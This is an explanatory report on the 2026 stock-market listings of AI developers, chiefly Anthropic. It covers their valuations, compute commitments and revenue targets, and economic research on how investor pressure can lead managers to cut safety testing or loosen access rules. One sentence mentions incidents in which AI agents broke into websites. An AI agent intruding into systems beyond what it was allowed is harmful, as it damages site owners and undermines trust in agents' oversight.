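# How stock-market listings and investor expectations affect AI developers' prices, access rules and safety restrictions

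## Which AI developers have sold shares to the public, and why?

At least four companies that develop large AI models sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026. Two Chinese start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax, did so in Hong Kong in January. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI developer xAI in February and sold shares in the United States in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed the first papers but postponed its sale to 2027. The two American sales are the largest initial public offerings ever, and both companies were worth more than a trillion dollars on their first day of trading.

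### What changes when a company lists

A company's initial public offering, or IPO, is its first sale of shares to the general public. Afterwards the shares trade on an exchange, such as Nasdaq in New York, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Before its IPO, a company raises money privately by agreeing a price with a limited group of funds and companies, which receive shares they cannot easily resell. O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion this way in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. For a listed company, this is its market value.

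Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its finances, governance and business risks. It may file a confidential draft first, so that SEC staff can comment before competitors and customers see the figures. It must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow, when executives pitch the shares to large investors. The banks running the sale (underwriters) collect orders during the roadshow and agree on the offer price with the company shortly before trading starts.

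Once listed, a company must publish regular accounts (quarterly, by long-standing American practice) and promptly disclose important events. Its share price also changes throughout the day. Anthropic's official valuation stayed at $965 billion from May to November because nobody negotiated a new one, but in the fortnight after listing the company's market value swung by hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff and early investors, who could previously sell shares only in occasional private deals, can now sell them on the stock market, although lock-up agreements usually make them wait some months.

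### How AI developers earn money

Software firms that build products on a model usually pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a 750-word answer costs one cent. A coding agent that reads and rewrites files for hours can use many millions of tokens. Individuals mostly pay a monthly subscription with a usage limit, and large organisations sign enterprise contracts that bundle staff accounts, metered use and support. Some companies, above all Google, also sell advertising. Anthropic focused early on business customers, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* largely credits that focus for its lead over OpenAI and xAI at the start of June 2026. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* notes that Anthropic is not developing an advertising network.

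AI developers' sales have grown so fast that a full year's total is out of date when it appears, so developers tend to quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's at $47 billion in late May 2026 (about $3.9 billion a month), up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic reports sales made through partners using the gross method, which includes the partner's cut. Futurum Group cautions that this makes its revenue look larger in comparison with that of developers that count only what they keep.

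### From Google to SpaceX

Google, a leading AI developer, listed in 2004 and bought the laboratory DeepMind in 2014, so most of its AI research has taken place inside a listed company. But Google's shareholders also own a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, and advertising profits have paid for the research. Investors in the Hong Kong listings, by contrast, bought shares in companies that did very little besides develop AI.

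Zhipu listed first, on 8 January. It raised HK$4.35 billion ($558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). The shares dipped below the offer price of HK$116.20 in early trading, then closed 12.4% above it, valuing the company at $7.4 billion. Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, called Zhipu the world's first developer of large language models to go public.

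MiniMax listed the next day, raising $619 million at HK$165 a share. The price more than doubled by the close, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Company MiniMax Sees Share Price Double on Day of IPO*. Investors bought the shares even though the company had lost $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). MiniMax earmarked 70% of the proceeds from the listing for research on large models over five years.

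SpaceX's June offering was more than a hundred times larger. The company had been worth $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after merging with xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion counting the extra shares that underwriters had the right to buy, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites the final prospectus. By the end of the first day the valuation was $2.1 trillion. About a month later the shares had fallen below their offer price, but they recovered, and in mid-November SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX is mostly a rocket and satellite business, so its share price is a poor guide to what investors think of xAI.

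### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, four days after its $65 billion private round, that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The public version followed in late October. On 5 November, a sell-off reduced the value of the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index by $2.5 trillion, and investors who had sounded keen began to seek better terms. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, describes three prospective buyers who wanted a valuation below $1.5 trillion, one of whom suggested about $1 trillion. One investor proposed raising $80 billion instead of up to $100 billion, and another suggested waiting.

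Anthropic seems to have conceded something on price and then recovered it. It set a range of $70 to $78 a share, valuing the company at roughly $1.26 to $1.4 trillion. Demand at the roadshow was strong, and on 18 November it priced the shares at $83, for a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Prospective buyers want a lower price, so the complaints of early November were partly bargaining.

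Under the final terms (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's public offering came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. At the same time, seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, for a combined $119.5 billion. Zinner's analysis of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) found that $12.5 billion of the private purchases, from Google and AMD, replaced financing that the two had already promised on conditions. Anthropic got that money sooner and without the conditions.

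Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened a third above the $83 offer price and lost half of that gain by the close. On 24 November they fell below the offer price for the first time, during a wider slump in technology shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quoted a fund manager who thought the offering "probably came in overpriced". Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reported a low of $75.61 that day. According to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), the shares bottomed on 25 November and closed at a record high on 3 December.

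Reported valuations of Anthropic over these weeks seem to contradict each other because they imply different share counts. The $1.75 trillion reported for the first day's close implies about 18 billion shares. This is the "fully diluted" count, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as staff options. Two weeks later, when the price was 23% higher, 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gave a valuation of only $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares, presumably those already issued. The table shows the valuation at each of the main prices using both counts.

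| Date | Share price | Valuation, 18.0bn shares | Valuation, 13.1bn shares | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $1.49tn | $1.09tn | Anthropic |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $2.01tn | $1.46tn | ABC News |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75tn | $1.27tn | ABC News |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.60tn | $1.16tn | Zinner |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.47tn | $1.07tn | Faridi |
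| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.33tn | $0.97tn | 快科技 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.18tn | $1.59tn | 快科技 |

Anthropic's share price is still volatile. On the morning of 4 December it touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). One cause is that the shares in the public offering make up only about 6% of the fully diluted total, so a modest change in demand moves the price a long way. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warned that insider sales and the end of the lock-ups would bring new supply, which has not yet reached the market.

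### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI said on 8 June that it too had submitted a confidential prospectus, but that a listing "may be a while". Reports later that month said it was leaning towards 2027. At the time, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. SpaceX's shares had just risen and then quickly lost their early gain.

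In September Altman gave another reason for delaying OpenAI's listing. A string of incidents in which AI agents broke into websites had alarmed the public, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman told Fortune that this made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also quotes him on the need for decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". In *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026), he says he is "happy" to do the safety work "as a private company".

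Safety cannot be the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI was already leaning towards one in June, before that alarm. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted the fears as valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a frightening future than about present concerns, when investors had more than $180 billion in the company and no exit near. Altman's argument, which assumes that a listed developer would find it harder to put safety ahead of revenue, still deserves attention whatever his motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development on the same weekend and took the company public ten weeks later.

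### Why developers list

The main reason for selling shares is the cost of computing. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of them for chips, data centres and related equipment, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. It had $146.6 billion in cash at the start of that period, enough to meet the year's commitments twice over without selling shares to the public. But even with the roughly $117 billion it kept from the November sales after fees, its cash would cover less than a third of the $900 billion. Customers, lenders or future shareholders must supply the rest.

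Private investors might have supplied more of the money. OpenAI's private round in March brought in $122 billion, slightly more than Anthropic raised in November from the public and its suppliers together. This weakens the common claim that developers have outgrown private capital. It is more plausible that private investors cannot fund rounds of this size every few months. By early November, OpenAI had reportedly found investors for only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted from its next round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion rather than the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for. That is consistent with such a limit, though one slow round in a falling market is weak evidence.

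Listing also lets a company sell shares to investors who seldom take part in private rounds. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Index funds have to buy a company's shares once it joins an index they track, and Dina cites an estimate that such funds could take up to 30% of the shares offered. The Chinese developers had less choice because their home market offers nothing like a $65 billion private round. Caixin Global (2026) presented Zhipu's listing as part of a wider turn to public markets to pay for model development.

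An IPO also serves existing shareholders who want to sell some of their shares. They sold only about 24 million shares in the offering itself, roughly 2% of the total, for just under $2 billion. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, accounted for more than $280 million each. Most holders benefit mainly from being able to sell later. Amazon, which owns about 14.6% of Anthropic, wrote up the value of its preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Until November, staff could only estimate what their options and shares were worth. Once the lock-ups end, they can sell on any trading day at the market price.

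## What must a developer earn to justify a trillion-dollar valuation?

An investor who paid $83 for an Anthropic share in November bought a small claim on profits that the company has mostly yet to make. Nobody knows how large those profits will be, but anyone can calculate how large they must be to justify the share price by making three assumptions: the yearly return that investors want, the price they will pay for a dollar of yearly profit once growth has slowed, and the fraction of revenue that the company will keep as profit.

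### From a share price to a revenue target

Anthropic's valuation at the offer price is roughly $1.5 trillion on the fully diluted count. If investors want 12% a year and the company pays no dividends, the whole return must come from a rising share price, so after five years the company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁵, or about $2.64 trillion. If it is then valued at 25 times its yearly profit, it must earn about $106 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue after all costs and taxes (a net margin of 25%), it needs revenue of about $423 billion. Both figures are somewhat higher than those of Google's parent, Alphabet, which earned about $100 billion on revenue of $350 billion in 2024.

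As a formula:

revenue needed = valuation × (1 + return)⁵ ÷ (earnings multiple × net margin)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was almost $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. To reach $423 billion in five years, revenue must grow by roughly 44% a year. The table shows the effect of changing each of the three assumptions separately, then all of them together.

| Case | Return | Earnings multiple | Net margin | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Yearly growth |
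|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 12% | 25 | 25% | $106bn | $423bn | 44% |
| Lower return | 8% | 25 | 25% | $88bn | $353bn | 39% |
| Higher return | 15% | 25 | 25% | $121bn | $483bn | 48% |
| Higher multiple | 12% | 35 | 25% | $76bn | $302bn | 35% |
| Lower multiple | 12% | 15 | 25% | $176bn | $705bn | 60% |
| Higher margin | 12% | 25 | 35% | $106bn | $302bn | 35% |
| Lower margin | 12% | 25 | 15% | $106bn | $705bn | 60% |
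| All three easier | 8% | 35 | 35% | $63bn | $180bn | 22% |
| All three harder | 15% | 15 | 15% | $201bn | $1,341bn | 82% |

The revenue target depends much more on the multiple and the margin than on the return. It rises more than sevenfold from the easiest case to the hardest, so two people who agree on Anthropic's present sales can still disagree widely about its valuation.

The revenue target also depends on the share count. Singh points out in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the prospectus supports both valuations, and the gap between them matches the gap between the two share counts. The larger count is the one to use here because holders of staff options will share in the profits, but it leaves out shares that Anthropic has yet to promise. If Anthropic issues 3% more shares each year to pay staff and raise money, the revenue target in the starting case rises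 to about $490 billion.

The required revenue also changes with the market. In the starting case, it rose from about $375 billion at the low of 25 November to $614 billion at the close on 3 December. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about 2031 in those eight days to justify such a large increase.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn now

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) had given the preliminary figure in October, and reports that used it showed growth falling from 145% to 45%.

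Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blames $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company still made money before share-based pay and the donation charges, though its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The net loss of $23.3 billion mostly reflects an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it recorded them as a larger liability as the company's value rose. The adjusted margin is therefore a fairer guide than the net loss, but even before share-based pay and tax it is well below the 25% in the starting case.

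Growth of 47% in three months is more than the starting case requires in a year, but reaching the target depends on how fast that growth slows. If the quarterly rate shrank by a fifth each quarter (to 37%, then 30%), revenue would reach about $364 billion a year after five years, somewhat short of the target. If the rate halved each quarter, revenue would level off near $105 billion a year. A single quarter of slower growth can therefore change an investor's forecast by hundreds of billions of dollars.

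In mid-August shareholders were suggesting a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic, but by late October they expected about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) attributes the change to the slowdown. In the starting case, the lower valuation reduces the revenue target from $564 billion to $423 billion.

The slowdown was probably not the only cause, since worries about AI spending also triggered a sell-off in large technology shares in late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by only about 4% on the preliminary figures, because traders already knew its summer had been poor. He blames unpopular model releases, data-retention problems with its Fable model and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to recover. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. According to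 Nolan's account of the prospectus, price cuts and contractual discounts together cost about $600 million between the two quarters, and growth would have been roughly 52% without them.

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the comparison rests on outside estimates. In *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a June note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 to $33 billion and Anthropic's at $47 billion. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time was 26 to 34 times its annualised revenue, while Anthropic's valuation was about 20 times. On the starting assumptions, OpenAI's annual revenue would have to reach about $240 billion in five years to justify its valuation, which means growing 49% to 57% a year.

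OpenAI also seems to spend more for each dollar it brings in. Rolfes calculated that it had 16 cents of annualised revenue for every dollar of equity it had ever raised, against Anthropic's 37 cents. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, called OpenAI "money-burning" and expected Anthropic to use its better margins to extend its lead. Some of that lead comes from different accounting, however. Rolfes told Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that OpenAI passes 20% of its revenue to Microsoft and leaves that share out of its total, whereas Anthropic reports gross revenue.

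### Estimates from $144 billion to $6 trillion

In a June note, Rolfes estimated how much free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment) Anthropic would need to justify its private valuation of $965 billion. If investors want a 12% annual return and growth settles at 3% a year after 2030, Anthropic needs $120 to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If free cash flow is 30% to 35% of revenue, that requires revenue of $345 to $450 billion. Anthropic would have four years to reach even the lower figure, which is about seven times the revenue it expected by the end of June.

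Scaled up to a $1.5 trillion valuation, the same method would require roughly $540 to $700 billion in 2030. That is much stricter than $423 billion a year later because the two calculations use different multiples. To an investor who wants a 12% return, a business growing by 3% a year forever is worth about 11 times its yearly cash flow. Paying 25 times earnings in 2031 makes sense only if fast growth will continue for years afterward.

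Rolfes thought Anthropic's valuation would depend on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The note's estimates were $180 to $290 billion for a margin below 35%, $550 to $875 billion for 40% to 50%, and $1.15 to $1.65 trillion for anything above 55%. Rolfes used reported computing costs to estimate a margin of 44% for the second quarter, and later told Lauricella that a $2 trillion valuation would require 70%.

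The prospectus complicated this test, because Anthropic's margin depends on how its research spending is counted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that the tokens Anthropic served to customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That gives a gross margin of about 85%, but it leaves out another $9.7 billion spent on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Investors usually treat research as a cost that a mature company can trim. Anthropic may not be able to, because models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue last quarter, according to Kitson. If it must replace its main models twice a year, much of the cost of developing the next ones is probably an operating cost, and Rolfes's lower figure is closer to the truth.

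Later estimates disagree even more widely:

- In July, Brookhart and colleagues thought a $6 trillion Anthropic possible as a base case, if it kept executing well.
- In October the research firm New Constructs called it the year's most ridiculous IPO and suggested it might be worth $144 billion. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, relays its calculation that $2 trillion would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035.
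- Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, set out what the New York University professor saw as the most likely path. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) puts the resulting value at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%. The best and worst cases for 2036 revenue were $1.5 trillion and $200 billion.
- Ten days before the listing, Khan (2026), in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, gave that figure as a base case.

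Damodaran's figures imply growth of about 31% a year, which is slower than the 44% in the starting case but has to last twice as long.

Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, dismisses the whole exercise, joking that the gap between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably results from assuming long-run growth of 3.5% instead of 3%. With Rolfes's 12% return, that change adds only about 6% to the value. But Phalippou is right that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Damodaran's best and worst cases for revenue, for example, differ by a factor of seven and a half.

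### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic orders computing capacity years before it knows what customers will buy. Published totals of what it has promised to pay range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different things.

The largest total, $900.9 billion, comes from Anthropic's prospectus as amended on 10 November. It consists of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). An amendment eight days earlier put comparable obligations at $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that depends on conditions or comes with termination rights, which leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments.

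The original October prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts they could find. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Kitson also uses $417 billion, but as a minimum that could nearly double if it included cancellable or planned contracts. These totals seem to overlap, so adding them would count some contracts twice. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the narrowest figure, $276.2 billion, which is the minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

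Kitson compares the $417 billion to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, but it is about six years at the third-quarter pace, and the payments are spread over almost two decades. The payment schedule is more informative. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion, including the $70.7 billion for the first year, falls due by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to grow by more than half to cover what the company has already ordered, even before paying wages. This is true whatever its share price does, and a private company with the same contracts would face the same pressure.

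Customers have promised Anthropic much less. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn found about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of June, less than three months' sales. Anthropic warns in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

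Fixed costs magnify the effect of a revenue shortfall on profit. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. If revenue had been 10% lower with the same costs, the operating loss would have quadrupled, from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. Once Anthropic has paid for computing capacity, selling it at almost any price is better than leaving it idle, so the company has a reason to cut prices or admit more users when demand is weak. Paying for idle capacity also makes it more expensive to hold back a finished model.

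Ordering too little computing is also costly. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, attributes the $5 billion of short-notice computing to higher demand than expected. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Taken literally, this means Anthropic has about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse than the plan. Its purchase commitments have since risen from $55 billion to about $314 billion, so the forecast behind the plan must have risen steeply too.

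Anthropic's position is less precarious than the totals suggest. By its own measure, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, so few of them have left, although they are free to. Mowshowitz also calculates that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, despite its reported losses.

### Falling prices and growing use

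Sceptics doubt that any developer can keep a 25% margin when its rivals sell similar models. Kitson cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best paid models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic itself warns in the prospectus that differences between advanced models "may narrow". Rolfes adds that Nvidia can afford to give good models away because cheap AI increases sales of its chips.

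Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of quality fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, or about 85% a year. A developer that kept selling the same quality would need usage to grow nearly sevenfold each year to keep its revenue constant.

Khan replies that total spending would not shrink even after a 90% price cut, as long as use keeps growing at its present pace. The recent record supports this, partly because most customers move to newer models that do more and cost more. At Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, downloadable models' share of the text handled rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Kothari (2026), in *Here's How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Building Economic Moats*, argues that network effects and the cost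 of entry will protect Anthropic and OpenAI.

Growing use can keep revenue from falling as prices drop, but the valuation depends on profit. If use grows tenfold while the price falls to a tenth, revenue stays the same, but profit shrinks unless the cost of serving each token falls as quickly as its price. So far the cost has fallen faster. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of serving tokens rose by 135% while its revenue rose by about 1,300%. But a shortage of chips can easily interrupt this trend, as it did in the third quarter.

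Sceptics also distrust the sources of the money. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models, so part of what they invest comes back to them as sales. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can pay chip rent with notes that accrue compound interest at 9%. If it issued all $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Such loans delay the need for cash but increase the amount that must eventually come from customers. The same exhibits show that, before the public could buy shares, Google had obtained the right to make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue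 targets.

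## Does stock-market pressure change how companies behave?

Investors cannot set Anthropic's prices or release dates, so their expectations matter only if they change what managers do. Most studies of other industries find that stock-market pressure changes how companies behave, and that managers cut back most readily on things outsiders cannot see, such as workers' safety. The effects are usually moderate, though, and some careful studies reach the opposite conclusion. The evidence comes from mines, factories and older technology companies, so applying it to AI developers takes some guesswork.

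### How expectations reach managers

Shareholders put pressure on companies most directly by voting. They elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, and even an investor with 2% of the shares can force a change if larger holders agree. This pressure is weak where founders hold shares with extra votes, or where, as at Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors. Five other forms of pressure depend on the share price or on contracts, so they also affect managers whom shareholders cannot dismiss.

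One reason companies care about their share price is that a higher price lets them raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have had to issue about 680 million shares at its low on 25 November, but only about 410 million at the close on 3 December. The difference matters to Anthropic because its computing bills are so large. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) adds that managers have a reason to inflate profits now if the company might sell shares later.

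Pay in shares also creates pressure. Staff and executives who own shares gain or lose money as the price changes, and a long slump makes it harder to keep researchers when rivals can offer them shares too. Executives also have a motive to lift the price just before they can sell. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) cites work by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, who found that listed companies cut spending on equipment, research and advertising when managers' shares were about to vest (become fully theirs).

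Investors also compare each quarter's results with the average forecast from analysts at banks and research firms. In an extreme example from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), eBay's share price fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast. A founder with most of the votes can keep the job after such a fall, but employees who own shares will still be poorer, and raising capital will be more expensive.

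Lenders and suppliers can write their expectations into contracts. A loan may require the borrower to keep its profits or cash above some level. Google attached revenue conditions to Anthropic's funding while Anthropic was still private, so a company can face this kind of pressure without being listed on a stock market.

A listed company can also buy other companies with its own shares, and it can buy more with the same number of shares when their price is higher. Asker and colleagues note that private companies usually cannot pay this way.

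*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why investors who hold shares for only days or weeks need not make companies short-sighted, though critics often blame them for it. If the share price rises as soon as a company announces a good long-term project, a trader can profit without waiting for the project to pay off. Problems arise when prices also move for reasons unrelated to the business, as Anthropic's share price seems to have done after its November low. This extra risk can make capital more expensive.

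### Why managers inflate results that investors see through

Stein's model shows why even a well-informed stock market may lead managers to raise this year's profit by damaging next year's. Many economists used to doubt this, because a company's share price should fall if investors know it has done this.

In a simplified version, a manager can shift an amount of profit, b, from the future to the present. Shifting it wastes value, and the waste (b²/2) grows faster than the amount shifted. The manager gives a weight of a, between 0 and 1, to today's share price and the remaining weight, 1 − a, to the company's long-run value. Each extra unit of reported profit raises today's share price by k. The manager therefore gains a·k·b today and loses (1 − a)·b²/2 later, and does best by choosing:

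b = a·k ÷ (1 − a)

| Weight on today's share price (a) | Profit shifted if k = 1 | Value wasted if k = 1 | Profit shifted if k = 3 | Value wasted if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

A manager who ignores today's share price shifts no profit from the future to the present. If the manager does care about today's price, tripling the share price's response to profit triples the amount shifted and multiplies the waste by nine.

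Now suppose investors understand all this. Take the manager with a = 0.25 and k = 3, who shifts 1 unit, and let the company's true profit be 10. The manager reports 11. Investors expect this, so they subtract 1 and value the company correctly. The shift misleads no one, but it still wastes 0.5 units of the company's future value. If the manager stopped and reported 10, investors would still subtract 1, because they cannot see the difference, and the share price would end up 3 too low. By the manager's own weights, reporting honestly would lose 0.75 and save only 0.375. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because managers and investors would both prefer honest reports but neither can count on them.

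Stein's full model illustrates how strong the temptation can be. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return, the manager plans to sell a tenth of their shares at today's price, and each extra dollar of profit raises investors' forecast for every later year by 50 cents. The manager will then sacrifice up to $1.83 of next year's profit to report one more dollar this year. A manager with no interest in today's price would sacrifice at most $1.10.

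Because the trap depends on what investors cannot see, Stein expects managers to protect spending on factories and other items that the accounts list separately, and to cut spending that is grouped under general expenses, such as looking after customers. Asker and colleagues extend the argument to spending that investors can see. Even investors who know exactly how much a company invests may not know how much it should invest, so a manager can still gain by investing too little.

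An AI developer could raise its current earnings in ways that may reduce later ones, such as by releasing a model early. Suppose a company plans six weeks of safety tests but stops after three, so that three more weeks of sales fall in the current quarter. Investors will see the sales and may learn how long the tests lasted, but few of them can judge whether the model needed six weeks. The company could also loosen its access rules, which would bring in paying customers now but make a serious incident more likely later. Or it could raise prices, which would increase revenue until customers had time to move to a rival.

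Anthropic's share price could respond strongly to such moves. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each dollar of its third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $88 of market value, so an extra $100 million of sales could add almost $9 billion to the valuation if investors mistook it for a lasting gain. Investors would probably discount some of it, but as the example shows, that does not remove the temptation to make such moves.

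Short-sighted managers can set prices too high or too low. Where customers find it hard to switch, a company can build loyalty by charging little at first, but a manager worried about this quarter will charge too much. In a temporary slump, the same manager may cut prices too far to keep sales up. Earlier work reviewed by Asker and colleagues found both. Roychowdhury (2006) found that companies discounted their products to meet short-term forecasts, while Baghai (2012) found that listed food retailers responded to pressure by raising prices relative to private competitors.

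Soon after Anthropic's confidential filing, Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that investors would end subsidised prices. It also predicted that Anthropic would work on making its coding tool cheaper to run before making it more capable. Both predictions assume that investors will reward profit, but investors may reward growth instead.

Investors have long paid for growth at companies that lose money, as they did with MiniMax. Stein's explanation is that a start-up's current profit reveals little about its future, so k is small and managers gain little by inflating profit. He repeats a joke among analysts of technology start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Start-ups still face pressure from the stock market, because investors must judge them by some other measure. Aghion and Stein (2008) study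 companies that must choose between faster sales growth and higher profit margins while investors' attention shifts between the two. A manager who cares about the share price has reason to favour whichever one investors are watching. Managers of an AI developer that investors value for growth would be tempted to inflate revenue by releasing models early, admitting more users or cutting prices, even at a loss.

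### What managers do to meet a forecast

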